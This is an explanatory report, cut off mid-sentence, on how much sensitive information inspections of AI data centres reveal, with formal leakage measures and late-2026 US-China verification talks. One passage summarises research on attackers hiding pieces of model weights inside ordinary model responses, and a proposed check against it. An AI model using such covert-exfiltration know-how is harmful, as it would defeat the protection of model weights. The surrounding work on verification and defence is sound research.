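# Measuring how much sensitive information inspections of AI facilities reveal

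## What an AI inspection checks and what it can give away

In an AI inspection, an outside party checks whether a company or state keeps to rules it has accepted about its AI systems. The inspector may be a person, a team or a government, and the host is the company or state whose facility is inspected. The facility is usually a data centre, a building full of specialised chips on which the host trains AI models (adjusts them on large amounts of data until they perform well) and then runs them for users.

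An inspector checking whether a host obeys a rule generally has to see more than the rule covers, and some of that may be secret. Arms control negotiators have faced this problem before. The 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive verification, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Whether AI agreements also leave out activities that require intrusive verification depends partly on how much an inspection reveals, which a trial inspection could measure.

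### What inspectors would look at

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides inspection into two tasks. The first is to check the computing that a host declares. Inspectors confirm that the host trained and ran its models as it claims, and that the models meet the rules' requirements, such as scoring below some limit on a test of dangerous abilities. The second is to check for computing that a host might hide, by confirming that the known data centres have no unexplained activity and that no secret ones exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists more specific targets, including the number and location of chips in use, the training data, and whether anyone uses a system in a particular field such as medicine or the military.

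To find these things out, inspectors can walk through the building and count chips, or read logs, the records of which jobs ran, when, and on how many machines. They can also attach sensors, for instance to the power supply, or question the model and score its answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, rates physical inspection as deployable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues add staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work, all of which need little new technology.

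A worked case shows why the checking exposes more than the answer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of AI training. Suppose such an agreement capped any one training run at $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. An inspector can estimate the size of a run by multiplying three numbers:

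$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{operations per chip per second}$$

Ten thousand chips that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second for 90 days perform about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is under the cap. Under the agreement, the inspector has to report only that the total is under the cap. But to calculate it, the inspector has counted the chips, read the length of the run from the logs and estimated how efficiently the host uses its hardware, and a competitor might want any of these three pieces of information.

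*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) distinguishes between people and software. People notice and remember what is around them, and nobody can prove that an inspector has forgotten what was on a screen. Software can be written to keep and transmit only what the job requires, and both sides can read the code beforehand to check this. This is the appeal of the many proposed systems in which a device or program processes the sensitive records and the inspector sees only a result. Human visits and automated checks can therefore fail in quite different ways, so a trial has to test them separately.

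### Four kinds of secret

Baker and colleagues name models, data and code as the information that most needs protection. For measuring leakage, it helps to divide the information into weights, architecture and training methods, training data, and military uses. These differ enormously in size, which strongly affects how a secret can get out of the building.

**Weights** are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Anyone who has them, and enough chips, can run the model. A model with one trillion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) No inspector could memorise that much, and a hundred pages of dense notes hold only about 2.4 million bits, less than a millionth of the total. But a network link that carries a billion bits a second could move the whole model in about four and a half hours, so the danger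 lies mostly in the equipment that inspectors bring or connect. A rival developer or state would gain most, because it would get the model without paying for a long training run. That advantage probably fades within months, as developers bring out better models. The potential for misuse fades more slowly, because a model that can help an attacker break into hospital computers can still do so after its maker has replaced it.

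**Architecture and training methods** cover how the model is designed and produced, including how many layers it has, how the work is spread over the chips, and the order in which it is trained on its data. A fairly full description might take four pages, or roughly 100,000 bits, and the most valuable trick in it might take one sentence. An expert could memorize that and leave with it. The information is most useful to those who already have chips and engineers but lack the idea, so a leading competitor gains far more than a criminal group. The trick stays secret until someone else discovers it, publishes it or hires an engineer who knows it.

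**Training data** is bulkier than the weights. Fifteen trillion word fragments, at about 17 bits each, make some 255 trillion bits before compression. But a litigant might value a single yes-or-no fact about the data more than the data set itself, such as whether a developer used a certain publisher's archive or the outputs of a rival's model. How long the information stays sensitive varies more here than anywhere else. Much of the text comes from the public web and was never secret, while medical records or intelligence reports can stay sensitive for decades.

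**Military uses** may amount to a single bit of information: whether the data centre does work for the armed forces. An inspector could learn this from a label on a rack, a visitor's badge, or a door that the agreed route avoids. Such information helps rival governments for a period that depends on the use. A plan for one operation may be out of date in a week, but the fact that a weapon depends on a certain model matters for as long as the weapon is in service.

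Limiting how much data leaves a site protects model weights fairly well but does little to hide military uses. The host is best placed to judge how quickly each secret loses its value. In a trial, the host could write down, before inspectors arrive, what each secret is worth and when it would stop mattering.

### Disclosure, leakage and harm

The permitted disclosure is what the parties agreed the inspector may learn. For the training cap, it is the one-word verdict. Leakage is anything the inspector learns about the host's secrets beyond the permitted disclosure and what was already known. If the inspector also learns that the run took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and that the host abandoned nine earlier attempts, both facts count as leakage.

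What counts as leakage depends on the agreement. Harack imagines a state that wants to show that its civilian computers really do civilian work. An agreement for that purpose would permit inspectors to learn whether a facility does military work. If the agreement instead covered the size of training runs, revealing the same information would be leakage, and possibly the most serious kind.

The "known already" part is the easiest to overlook. The inspector's prior is what they believed about a secret before the visit, expressed as probabilities. An inspector who learns where a large data centre stands has learned nothing new, because, as War on the Rocks points out, the building and its power source are visible from outside. If published estimates already put the training run between $2 \times 10^{25}$ and $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the exact figure only narrows that range. The nine abandoned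 attempts are entirely new information. A trial that counted every sensitive fact in the inspectors' notes would score all three the same and overstate how much the inspection revealed.

Sources disagree about how much rivals could learn from basic information about AI development. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most or all leading developers in the United States and China probably understand the industry's general technical metrics already, so publishing them would hardly change the balance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more cautious, warning of a "transparency-security tradeoff" in which basic information such as location or computing capacity could expose other strategic secrets. Both could be right, because a number that is harmless alone may be revealing when combined with other information. Noahpinion's argument is also about industry-wide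 metrics, which leaves open what rivals know about a particular company's methods.

How much an inspection leaks depends on who is inspecting. An intelligence service starts out knowing much more than a team of academics playing the part of inspectors. It may learn less than they would from seeing a chip count, because it already had a good estimate, and more from seeing a cable layout, because it knows what to compare the layout with. A trial with volunteers therefore doesn't directly measure how much an intelligence service would learn.

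Harm is different from leakage, which is the amount of information an inspector gains. An inspector who memorised the order in which ten thousand chips, each with its own serial number, sit in their racks would gain more than 100,000 bits of nearly worthless information. Confirmation of a military programme that the inspector already thought 90 per cent likely is only a fraction of a bit, yet it could be enough for a government to act on. Leakage is easier to measure because it depends only on what the inspector knew before and after the inspection. Estimating harm also requires someone to assign a value to each secret, and hosts have a strong incentive to set those values high.

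### Completeness, soundness and privacy

A check has to reliably pass an honest host (completeness), reliably catch a cheating one (soundness), and leak little information (privacy, in the sense used here). The first two terms come from the mathematics of proofs, where the party in the host's role is called the "prover" and the party in the inspector's role is called the "verifier". Writers on AI verification often call the host and inspector by those names.

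An inspection should catch cheats, clear honest hosts and protect the host's secrets. A useless check can easily do perfectly on two of the three. An inspector who declares every host compliant without visiting never fails an honest one and leaks nothing, but catches no cheats. An inspector who declares every host a cheat without visiting also leaks nothing and catches every cheat, but fails every honest host. An inspector who copies every disk in the building and studies the copies for a year may get nearly every verdict right, but learns all the host's secrets.

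Low leakage alone is very little evidence that an inspection works. For example, a host might cover half the racks, a common form of managed access (negotiated limits on what inspectors see), and cut leakage by half. If the covers also hide the racks where a cheating host would put undeclared chips, the inspection becomes less sound, meaning less able to catch cheating. A trial can detect this problem only if some of its hosts cheat.

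Completeness also affects privacy. When an honest host fails a check, its natural defence is to open more records and allow a second visit. A method that leaks little in a normal visit but raises a false alarm in one visit out of ten may therefore leak a good deal over several years. To measure this leakage, a trial would have to simulate the dispute after a failed check and count what the host reveals while clearing its name.

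The inspector may have secrets as well. Harack notes that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a host who sees the questions in advance can train the model to pass them. The second problem is one of soundness, and it limits how far the parties can protect the host by showing it everything the inspector intends to do.

### The position in late 2026

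Governments have started to talk about AI but have not agreed to inspections. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents. He presented this as a channel for communication rather than a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within the week the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents, with a further exchange due in November, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Protecting secrets is a concern even in this modest arrangement. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that how long the channel lasts would depend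 on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained in public how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This promise is among the hardest to inspect, because the evidence would lie inside the military systems that each government most wants to hide. Trump also told a summit of Pacific economies that week that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

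Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, a group including Chinese and Western scholars set out three complementary approaches in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing. Researchers disagree about how much remains to be done. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Harack thinks existing hardware protections are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them to keep state secrets from a determined great power. Baker and colleagues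 expect that hosts could get round most checks built on chips and sensors until the technology improves. They call for pilot programmes and red teaming, in which friendly experts try to defeat a system.

Companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These auditors will monitor model safety for companies that chose to hire them, which is a much easier setting than an inspection by a rival state. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of what inspectors learned beyond the agreed result in a trial inspection of an AI facility, though companies or governments may have run undisclosed exercises.

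## Formal measures of what an inspector has learned

Measuring leakage means comparing what an inspector believed before and after the visit. The mathematics comes partly from nuclear disarmament, where a state wants to prove that it is dismantling real warheads without revealing their design, and partly from computer security, where researchers calculate how much an attacker can learn about a password or key from a program's output. The main measures all use bits, but they can rank the same two inspections in opposite orders.

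### Learning as a change in belief

Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, set out to compare methods of inspecting warheads, whatever technology each method uses. They call the secret $\Theta$. It might be the mix of isotopes in a warhead, which varies slightly from one warhead to the next, so its values follow a distribution $p_{\text{true}}(\Theta)$ that only the owner knows. The inspector starts with a prior, $p_0(\Theta)$, and then sees some data, $X$. Both sides understand the instrument, so they agree on $p(x|\theta)$, the chance of getting the reading $x$ when the secret is $\theta$. After the reading, the inspector updates the prior by Bayes' rule:

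$$p_0(\theta|x) = \frac{p(x|\theta)\,p_0(\theta)}{p_0(x)}$$

Here $p_0(x)$ is how likely the inspector thought that reading was. The left-hand side is the posterior, meaning the inspector's belief after the reading. If the true value for the inspected item is $\theta^*$, the inspector has learned

$$\log_2 \frac{p_0(\theta^*|x)}{p_0(\theta^*)} \text{ bits}$$

This is the number of times the inspector's probability for the truth has doubled. It is negative if the reading was misleading and lowered that probability.

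Suppose a data centre has many halls and half of them are used for military work, but the inspector thinks only one in ten is. The agreement lets the inspector read a power meter in each hall for another purpose. The pattern of power use also suggests whether the hall's work is military, and this indication is correct 80 per cent of the time. If the inspector judges each hall separately, there are four possible outcomes.

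| Work in the hall | Meter points to | Share of halls | Probability given to the truth, before and after | Learning (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Military | 40% | 10% → 31% | +1.62 |
| Military | Civilian | 10% | 10% → 3% | −1.89 |
| Civilian | Civilian | 40% | 90% → 97% | +0.11 |
| Civilian | Military | 10% | 90% → 69% | −0.38 |

The average over all the halls is 0.47 bits per reading. Macdonald and Kemp derive a general formula for this average. Bayes' rule lets them replace $p_0(\theta|x)/p_0(\theta)$ with $p(x|\theta)/p_0(x)$, and averaging over all items and readings then gives

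$$\text{expected learning} = \sum_{x,\theta} p_{\text{true}}(x,\theta)\,\log_2\frac{p(x|\theta)}{p_0(x)}$$

They then multiply and divide inside the logarithm by $p_{\text{true}}(x)$, the real frequency of each reading. The sum splits in two:

$$\text{expected learning} = \underbrace{I(\Theta;X)}_{\text{natural}} + \underbrace{D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}}(X)\,\|\,p_0(X)\big)}_{\text{corrective}}$$

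The first term is the **mutual information** between the secret and the data, which measures how closely the two go together. An inspector whose prior was exactly right would learn this much on average. The second term is a **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. In the formula, it measures how badly the inspector predicted the readings. For the data centre, natural learning is 0.28 bits and corrective learning is 0.19 bits.

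The host can calculate natural learning because it knows its own halls and how the meter behaves, but to calculate corrective learning it has to guess what the inspector believed beforehand. Since a KL divergence is never negative, natural learning is a lower bound on the average amount learned, which has no general upper bound. With a perfect meter, an inspector who gave military work a one-in-a-million chance would learn about 20 bits from a single reading in a military hall, even though the secret is only a yes or no.

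The lower bound is much less useful for a secret that has only one value. Macdonald and Kemp show that natural learning is then zero, because the true distribution has no variation for the data to reflect. The share of halls that do military work is one such secret. After a hundred readings, the inspector could estimate the share fairly well, but all of that learning would be corrective. A developer's latest model also has only one architecture and one set of weights. For most secrets at an AI facility, then, the host's unaided calculation would give zero even if the inspection revealed everything. The organisers of a trial could avoid this problem by drawing invented secrets at random from a known list, so that the true distribution varies.

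The amount an inspector learns also differs from how much the inspector ends up knowing. An inspector who correctly starts at 50 per cent for each hall learns 0.28 bits per reading, compared with 0.47 for the misinformed inspector. Yet the well-informed inspector finishes closer to the truth, on average 0.72 bits short of certainty compared with 1.27, where the shortfall is $-\log_2$ of the probability the inspector finally gives to the truth. Macdonald and Kemp note more generally that assuming a very inaccurate prior increases corrective learning but does not necessarily leave the inspector with the most accurate belief. A trial that reports only the amount learned could therefore make poorly informed volunteers appear to pose a greater risk than an intelligence service.

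### Uncertainty and accuracy

The usual way to measure learning is by the fall in **Shannon entropy**, which is the amount of uncertainty in a set of beliefs:

$$H(p) = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$$

Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and largest for someone who thinks every possibility equally likely. Macdonald and Kemp reject it as a measure of what an inspector has learned, for three reasons. The average fall in entropy equals the mutual information only if the inspector's prior is the true distribution, and in that case the owner would have no private information left to protect. For continuous quantities, entropy can be negative or undefined. Most importantly, entropy doesn't depend on whether the inspector is right, so it falls even when an inspector becomes convinced of a wrong answer, which no owner would count as a leak.

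*Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2005) shows that the opposite error also occurs. In its example, the password is C, but an attacker is 98 per cent sure that it is A and gives B and C a 1 per cent chance each. The attacker tries A, and the system rejects it. B and C are now equally likely, so the attacker's entropy has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, and by the usual measure nothing has leaked. But the probability the attacker gives to C, the correct password, has risen from 1 to 50 per cent, a gain of 5.64 bits. If the password had been A, the system's confirmation would have conveyed only 0.03 bits.

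Macdonald and Kemp wrote that they could not find their measure in earlier literature, but for a single item it is the same as the one Clarkson and colleagues had used. Clarkson and colleagues also proved that what an attacker learns over repeated attempts adds up. If the attacker next tries B and fails, that adds 1 bit, and the total of 6.64 bits is what it takes to go from 1 per cent to certainty. Researchers running a trial with several visits can therefore score each visit and add the scores, provided that the belief at the end of one visit is the starting point for the next.

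To test their measure, Macdonald and Kemp simulated 10,000 warheads, each with one secret number scattered around 40. The simulated inspector initially treated every value in a set range as equally likely, then took up to 100 noisy readings of each warhead, like those from a radiation counter. On average, the new measure and the entropy measure tracked the inspector's error almost equally well. But in individual cases, the correlation with the error in the inspector's best estimate was 0.88 for the new measure and 0.45 for entropy.

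In a second simulation, the owner scrambled the readings by adding a secret random number. The inspector's estimates settled on a wrong value, on average 9.5 away from the mean. The entropy measure rose almost as before, as if the inspector were learning, while the new measure fell in nearly all cases.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The new measure uses the probability that the inspector assigns to the true value, so it was bound to track accuracy more closely than a measure that ignores the true value. The simulations also involve only one invented quantity and an inspector who reasons perfectly. They do show how often the two measures disagree in individual cases, which matters because a trial inspection is an individual case. The scrambling result also holds only if the secret number stays secret. An inspector who kept the readings and later obtained that number could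 reanalyze them and learn what the owner had hidden.

### The chance of a correct guess

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a small chance of a severe leak. Suppose a host protects its model weights with a random 1,000-bit key. One kind of inspection always reveals 10 bits of the key. Another usually reveals nothing, but in one visit out of 100 it reveals the whole key, perhaps because someone leaves it on a screen. The mutual information is 10 bits for the first and $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$ bits for the second. Few hosts would think them equally bad, because the first leaves 990 bits unknown, which is still far too many to guess, while the second has a 1 per cent chance of giving away the model.

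The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed a measure that separates such cases. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone (2016), in *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information*, set out his argument. Smith starts from what he calls the vulnerability of a secret, the probability that an attacker guesses it in one try. Before the inspection, the best guess is the most likely value:

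$$V(\Theta) = \max_\theta p(\theta)$$

Afterwards, the best guess depends on the data, so the vulnerability is an average over everything the inspector might see:

$$V(\Theta|X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\max_\theta p(\theta|x)$$

**Min-entropy leakage** is the ratio of the two, in bits:

$$L = \log_2 \frac{V(\Theta|X)}{V(\Theta)}$$

Before either inspection, the chance of guessing the key is $2^{-1000}$. The first inspection raises it to $2^{-990}$, so the leakage is 10 bits. The second raises it from $2^{-1000}$ to about 1 in 100, so the leakage is $\log_2(0.01 \times 2^{1000})$, or about 993 bits.

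| | Always reveals 10 bits | Reveals the whole key once in 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key afterwards | $2^{-990}$ | about 1 in 100 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 10 bits | about 993 bits |

In one of Smith's examples, the two measures rank two programs in opposite order. Each program handles a 1,000-bit secret number. The first reveals the whole number if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise reveals only that it is not. The second always reveals the last 126 bits. The mutual information is 125.17 bits for the first program and 126 for the second, so the second looks slightly worse by that measure. But an attacker has about a one in eight chance of guessing the secret after running the first program, and a chance of $2^{-874}$ after running the second.

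Macdonald and Kemp's average has the same weakness. As Smith pointed out about the earlier measure by Clarkson and colleagues, a belief-based average equals mutual information when the attacker's prior is correct. For a random key, it would be 10 bits for both inspections. The scores for individual visits would still show the difference, since 99 visits would score zero and one would score 1,000, so a trial should publish those scores as well as their mean. However, ten visits would have about a 90 per cent chance of showing no leak, so a short series could easily miss it.

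Min-entropy leakage can also be misleading, because it depends only on the chance of guessing the secret on the first try. An inspector who learns 980 bits of the key has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the rest in one try. The min-entropy leakage is therefore 980 bits, less than the 993 bits for the inspection that usually reveals nothing. But a computer could try the million or so remaining combinations in moments, so the inspector effectively has the key.

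### Leakage that depends on the inspector's aims

In the data centre with the power meter, an inspector who thinks each hall has a 10 per cent chance of doing military work will guess "civilian" before the reading. After a reading that points to military work, the chance rises to 31 per cent, but the best guess is still "civilian". The reading never changes the guess, so the min-entropy leakage calculated from the inspector's own probabilities is zero, even though a government might act on a 31 per cent chance.

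**g-leakage**, which Alvim and other researchers developed, deals with this by describing what the inspector wants. A gain function $g(w,\theta)$ states how much the inspector benefits from taking action $w$ when the secret is $\theta$. The inspector picks the action with the highest expected gain:

$$V_g(\Theta) = \max_w \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,g(w,\theta)$$

The value after the inspection is again an average over the possible data, with the best action chosen for each reading. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) defines the leakage as $\log_2$ of the ratio of the value after the inspection to the value before it. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which the only action is to guess the whole secret, and the gain is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Other gain functions can allow a million guesses or give partial credit for an approximate answer.

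Suppose a government gains 1 point for ignoring a civilian hall, 5 points for raising the alarm about a military one, and nothing for a mistake. Before the reading, its best policy is to ignore every hall, for an expected 0.9 points. Afterwards, it does better to raise the alarm whenever the meter indicates military work, for an expected 1.12 points. The g-leakage is $\log_2(1.12/0.9)$, or about 0.32 bits. Only the inspector's aim has changed from the previous example, so to use this measure the host has to guess the inspector's aims as well as the prior.

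All these calculations assume that the inspector's beliefs reliably predict how often the guess succeeds. Hamadou and colleagues instead let the inspector guess from a possibly mistaken belief, and calculate the score from the true probabilities. The misinformed inspector, who always guesses "civilian", is right half the time both before and after the readings. An inspector with the correct prior would improve from being right 50 per cent of the time to 80 per cent.

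*A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) shows why this matters when scoring something that has already happened. In its example, a company answers a yes-or-no question about health data but flips the answer a third of the time. The true answer is "no", but an attacker sees "yes" and guesses "yes" with two-thirds confidence. The company then adds a second step that changes some of the "yes" answers to "no". A second attacker sees "no" and correctly guesses "no", with a confidence of only five-ninths. By the traditional measure, the extra step has made the data safer, even though only the second attacker is right. The paper therefore separates the attacker's belief, which determines the guess, from the best available knowledge of the truth, which determines the score. A trial can do the same, because the host knows the true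 answers and can mark the inspectors' guesses against them.

### Giving some secrets more weight

A facility has many secrets, and a total in bits treats them all alike. Macdonald and Kemp suggest that the owner calculate the learning for each secret separately and then add the results with weights:

$$\text{total} = \sum_i w_i \times \text{learning about secret } i$$

Suppose one inspection route leaks 40 bits about how the racks are arranged and 0.1 bits about military use, while another leaks 400 bits and 0.02 bits. Without weights, the first route looks ten times safer. If the host counts each bit about the racks as 0.01 points and each bit about military use as 100 points, the first route scores 10.4 and the second scores 6, so the second is safer.

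Macdonald and Kemp say the host is unlikely to share these weights because they are sensitive themselves. A heavy weight on military use would strongly suggest that the host has some, and even the order of the weights would show a rival's spies where to look first. But if the weights stay private, nobody else can check the total, and a host that dislikes a certain kind of inspection could adjust them afterwards to make that inspection look dangerous. One compromise would be to publish the unweighted score for each secret on an agreed list and let every host apply its own weights in private. The host could also deposit its weights in a sealed or encrypted form before the trial, so that a neutral party could later confirm that they had not changed.

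A weighted sum fails when secrets are worth more together than apart. In *When Not All Bits Are Equal*, Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider give the example of an encrypted file and its key, each nearly worthless without the other. They assign a worth to every combination of facts, and a combination must be worth at least as much as any of its parts. They also raise the worth of harmless facts that point to sensitive ones. If a postcode, date of birth and gender together identify a person 60 per cent of the time, that combination should be worth at least 60 per cent as much as the person's identity. Power readings that hint at military work would gain worth in the same way.

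This approach also removes an arbitrary feature of bit counts, which depend on how someone writes the information down. In one of their examples, a house's location takes 129 bits as a postal address and 69 bits as map coordinates, though both reveal the same place. However, the approach requires many more judgments. Twenty separate facts have more than a million possible combinations, so in practice a host would have to pick out the few that matter.

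### When nobody knows the inspector's prior

All these measures start from the inspector's prior, which the host doesn't know. The organisers of a trial can ask their own inspectors to write down their beliefs in advance, but a rival state won't reveal what its intelligence services already believe, since that would tell the host which of its secrets had already leaked.

One reply is to repeat the calculation for a range of priors and see how much the result changes. In the data centre, expected learning per reading is 0.28 bits for an inspector who initially gives military work a 50 per cent chance, 0.47 bits for one who gives it 10 per cent, and 0.58 bits for one who gives it 1 per cent. The average never exceeds 0.60 bits, however low the prior, because the meter is wrong too often for any reading to be conclusive. Differential privacy limits learning in a similar way, by adding deliberate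 noise. With a perfect meter, the result would grow without limit as the prior became more extreme, and the host would have to decide which priors were plausible. Clarkson and colleagues do this by setting a minimum probability that an attacker gives to any possibility. If the inspector gives military work at least a 10 per cent chance, they can learn at most 3.3 bits about a military hall, even from a perfect meter.

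The other reply is to assume the worst case. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) reports a proof that the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors, a form of channel capacity, is also the largest average g-leakage over all priors and all gain functions. The host then doesn't need to know the inspector's beliefs or aims. For the power meter, this maximum is 0.68 bits, well above the 0.32 bits for the government that raises the alarm.

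The worst-case figure limits how much the inspection improves the inspector's average results, but it does not limit corrective learning. By this standard, a perfect meter reveals at most 1 bit about a yes-or-no secret, because it can at most double the chance of guessing the answer. By Macdonald and Kemp's measure, the inspector who had put the odds of military work at one in a million learns 20 bits from the same meter.

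## Upper limits on leakage from privacy research and cryptography

A host that doesn't know what an inspector believes can still limit leakage by controlling how the inspection's output depends on the host's secrets. The host can restrict the number of possible outputs, add random noise to them, or send only messages that the inspector could have generated without the host's help. Computer scientists have proved a guarantee for each approach, but each guarantee rests on assumptions that may fail in a real facility.

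### Counting the possible outcomes

Suppose an inspection device can give $N$ different outputs. Its min-entropy leakage, the factor by which it raises the chance of guessing a secret in one try, is then at most $\log_2 N$ bits. For a secret $\theta$ and an output $x$, the largest possible leakage over all priors is

$$\log_2 \sum_x \max_\theta p(x|\theta)$$

The sum has $N$ terms, each a probability of at most 1, so it is at most $N$. A yes-or-no verdict has $N = 2$ and therefore leaks at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. For the power meter that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the sum is $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$, which gives the worst case of 0.68 bits calculated earlier.

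*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) proves that this limit also applies to any other secret the inspector tries to infer from the data, even one the inspector chooses only after seeing the output. The host also doesn't need to trust the device's software, because even a program written to leak as much as possible can't send more than one bit in a one-bit verdict.

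Suppose the device gives 1,000 one-bit verdicts a day, so it leaks at most 365,000 bits a year. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A year of verdicts could reveal about 5 parts in 100 million of it, and sending the whole model would take about 22 million years. But sending a 100,000-bit description of the architecture would take 100 days, and a single verdict could reveal whether a hall does military work.

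Most inspections would reveal much less than the upper limit. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks one guess at a random 64-bit password. The answer is almost certainly "no", so on average it conveys only about $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ bits of Shannon information, whereas the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds would convey a full bit. An inspector who chooses the questions can therefore learn much more than one who receives the same routine verdict on every job.

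*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) extends the limit to inspectors who choose each question after seeing the previous answers. If the system has no randomness, the host counts the sequences of outputs that the inspector could see under the best strategy. This suggests that the host can reduce leakage by making the device stop at the first "no", so that only the timing of that "no" can vary, if it occurs at all. A year of verdicts then has 365,001 possible outcomes instead of $2^{365{,}000}$, and the limit falls to about 18.5 bits. However, a false alarm also stops the inspections, and every restart adds possible outcomes.

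The count must include every outcome the inspector can tell apart. A device that can answer "yes" or "no", refuse to answer, or show an error message has four outcomes, or 2 bits. If the answer can arrive in any second of a given minute, there are 240 outcomes, or 7.9 bits, and the yearly limit rises to about 2.9 million bits. Issa and colleagues describe an attack that used the timing of keystrokes on an encrypted connection to cut the number of passwords to try by a factor of at least 250. To remove these extra outcomes, the host could release every answer at a fixed time and replace refusals and errors with "no", but honest hosts would then fail whenever their equipment broke down.

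An inspector who questions the model directly gets far more information than a verdict contains, because at 17 bits per word fragment, a response of 1,000 fragments could carry up to 17,000 bits. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) study attackers who hide pieces of the weights in ordinary responses. They propose checking whether the model would really have produced the text, and they estimate that this extends the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

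This guarantee is useful for devices but not for visits, because nobody can list everything an inspector might notice while walking through a data hall.

The limit is also an average over outcomes, so a single rare outcome can reveal much more. If an error message appears only when a hall runs a certain military program, an inspector who sees the message knows the hall is running that program. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) proposes scoring each outcome separately for this reason. Before a trial, the host could check the list of outcomes for any that would reveal a secret on its own.

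### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what an inspector can learn from any single output, however rare, by adding randomness. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 for databases about people, and the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google now use it. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in only one record. As Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) set out in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, a randomised method $M$ is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set of outputs $S$,

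$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

At ε = 0, the output doesn't depend on the records. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.105, and at ε = 2 by a factor of at most 7.4. The host has to decide what counts as a record, which might be a document in the training data, a job in the log, or the type of work done in one hall.

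By Bayes' rule, a differentially private output can multiply the inspector's odds on a fact about one record by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, if the other records contain no clues to that fact. In the measure used by Macdonald and Kemp, the inspector can learn at most $1.44\varepsilon$ bits about the fact from each output. This limit holds even if the inspector's prior is badly wrong, so differential privacy, unlike counting outcomes, also limits corrective learning.

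The values of ε add up when the host releases several outputs about the same records, a property called composition. Twenty inspections at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 2, so they can multiply the inspector's odds by at most e², or about 7.4. If the inspector initially gives military work a 10 per cent chance, the odds are 1 to 9. They could rise to 0.82 to 1, or about 45 per cent, if every output pointed as strongly as possible towards military work. But 365,000 verdicts at ε = 0.1 could add up to 36,500, which gives no meaningful protection. To keep the total at 2, the host would have to reduce ε to about 0.0000055 for each verdict, unless each record affected only a few of them.

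A looser version of the definition adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality. The host has to choose δ carefully, because an inspection that reveals a whole key once in 100 visits satisfies this version with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that the guarantee is meaningful if δ is below about $\varepsilon^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. For 10,000 records at ε = 0.1, this limit is one in a million. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives advice on judging such claims and could help a neutral referee in a trial.

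### What noise does to the verdict

The simplest way to make a yes-or-no verdict differentially private is **randomised response**, in which the device sometimes gives the wrong answer on purpose. If it tells the truth with probability $p$, the definition requires $p/(1-p) \le e^{\varepsilon}$, so the most accurate choice is

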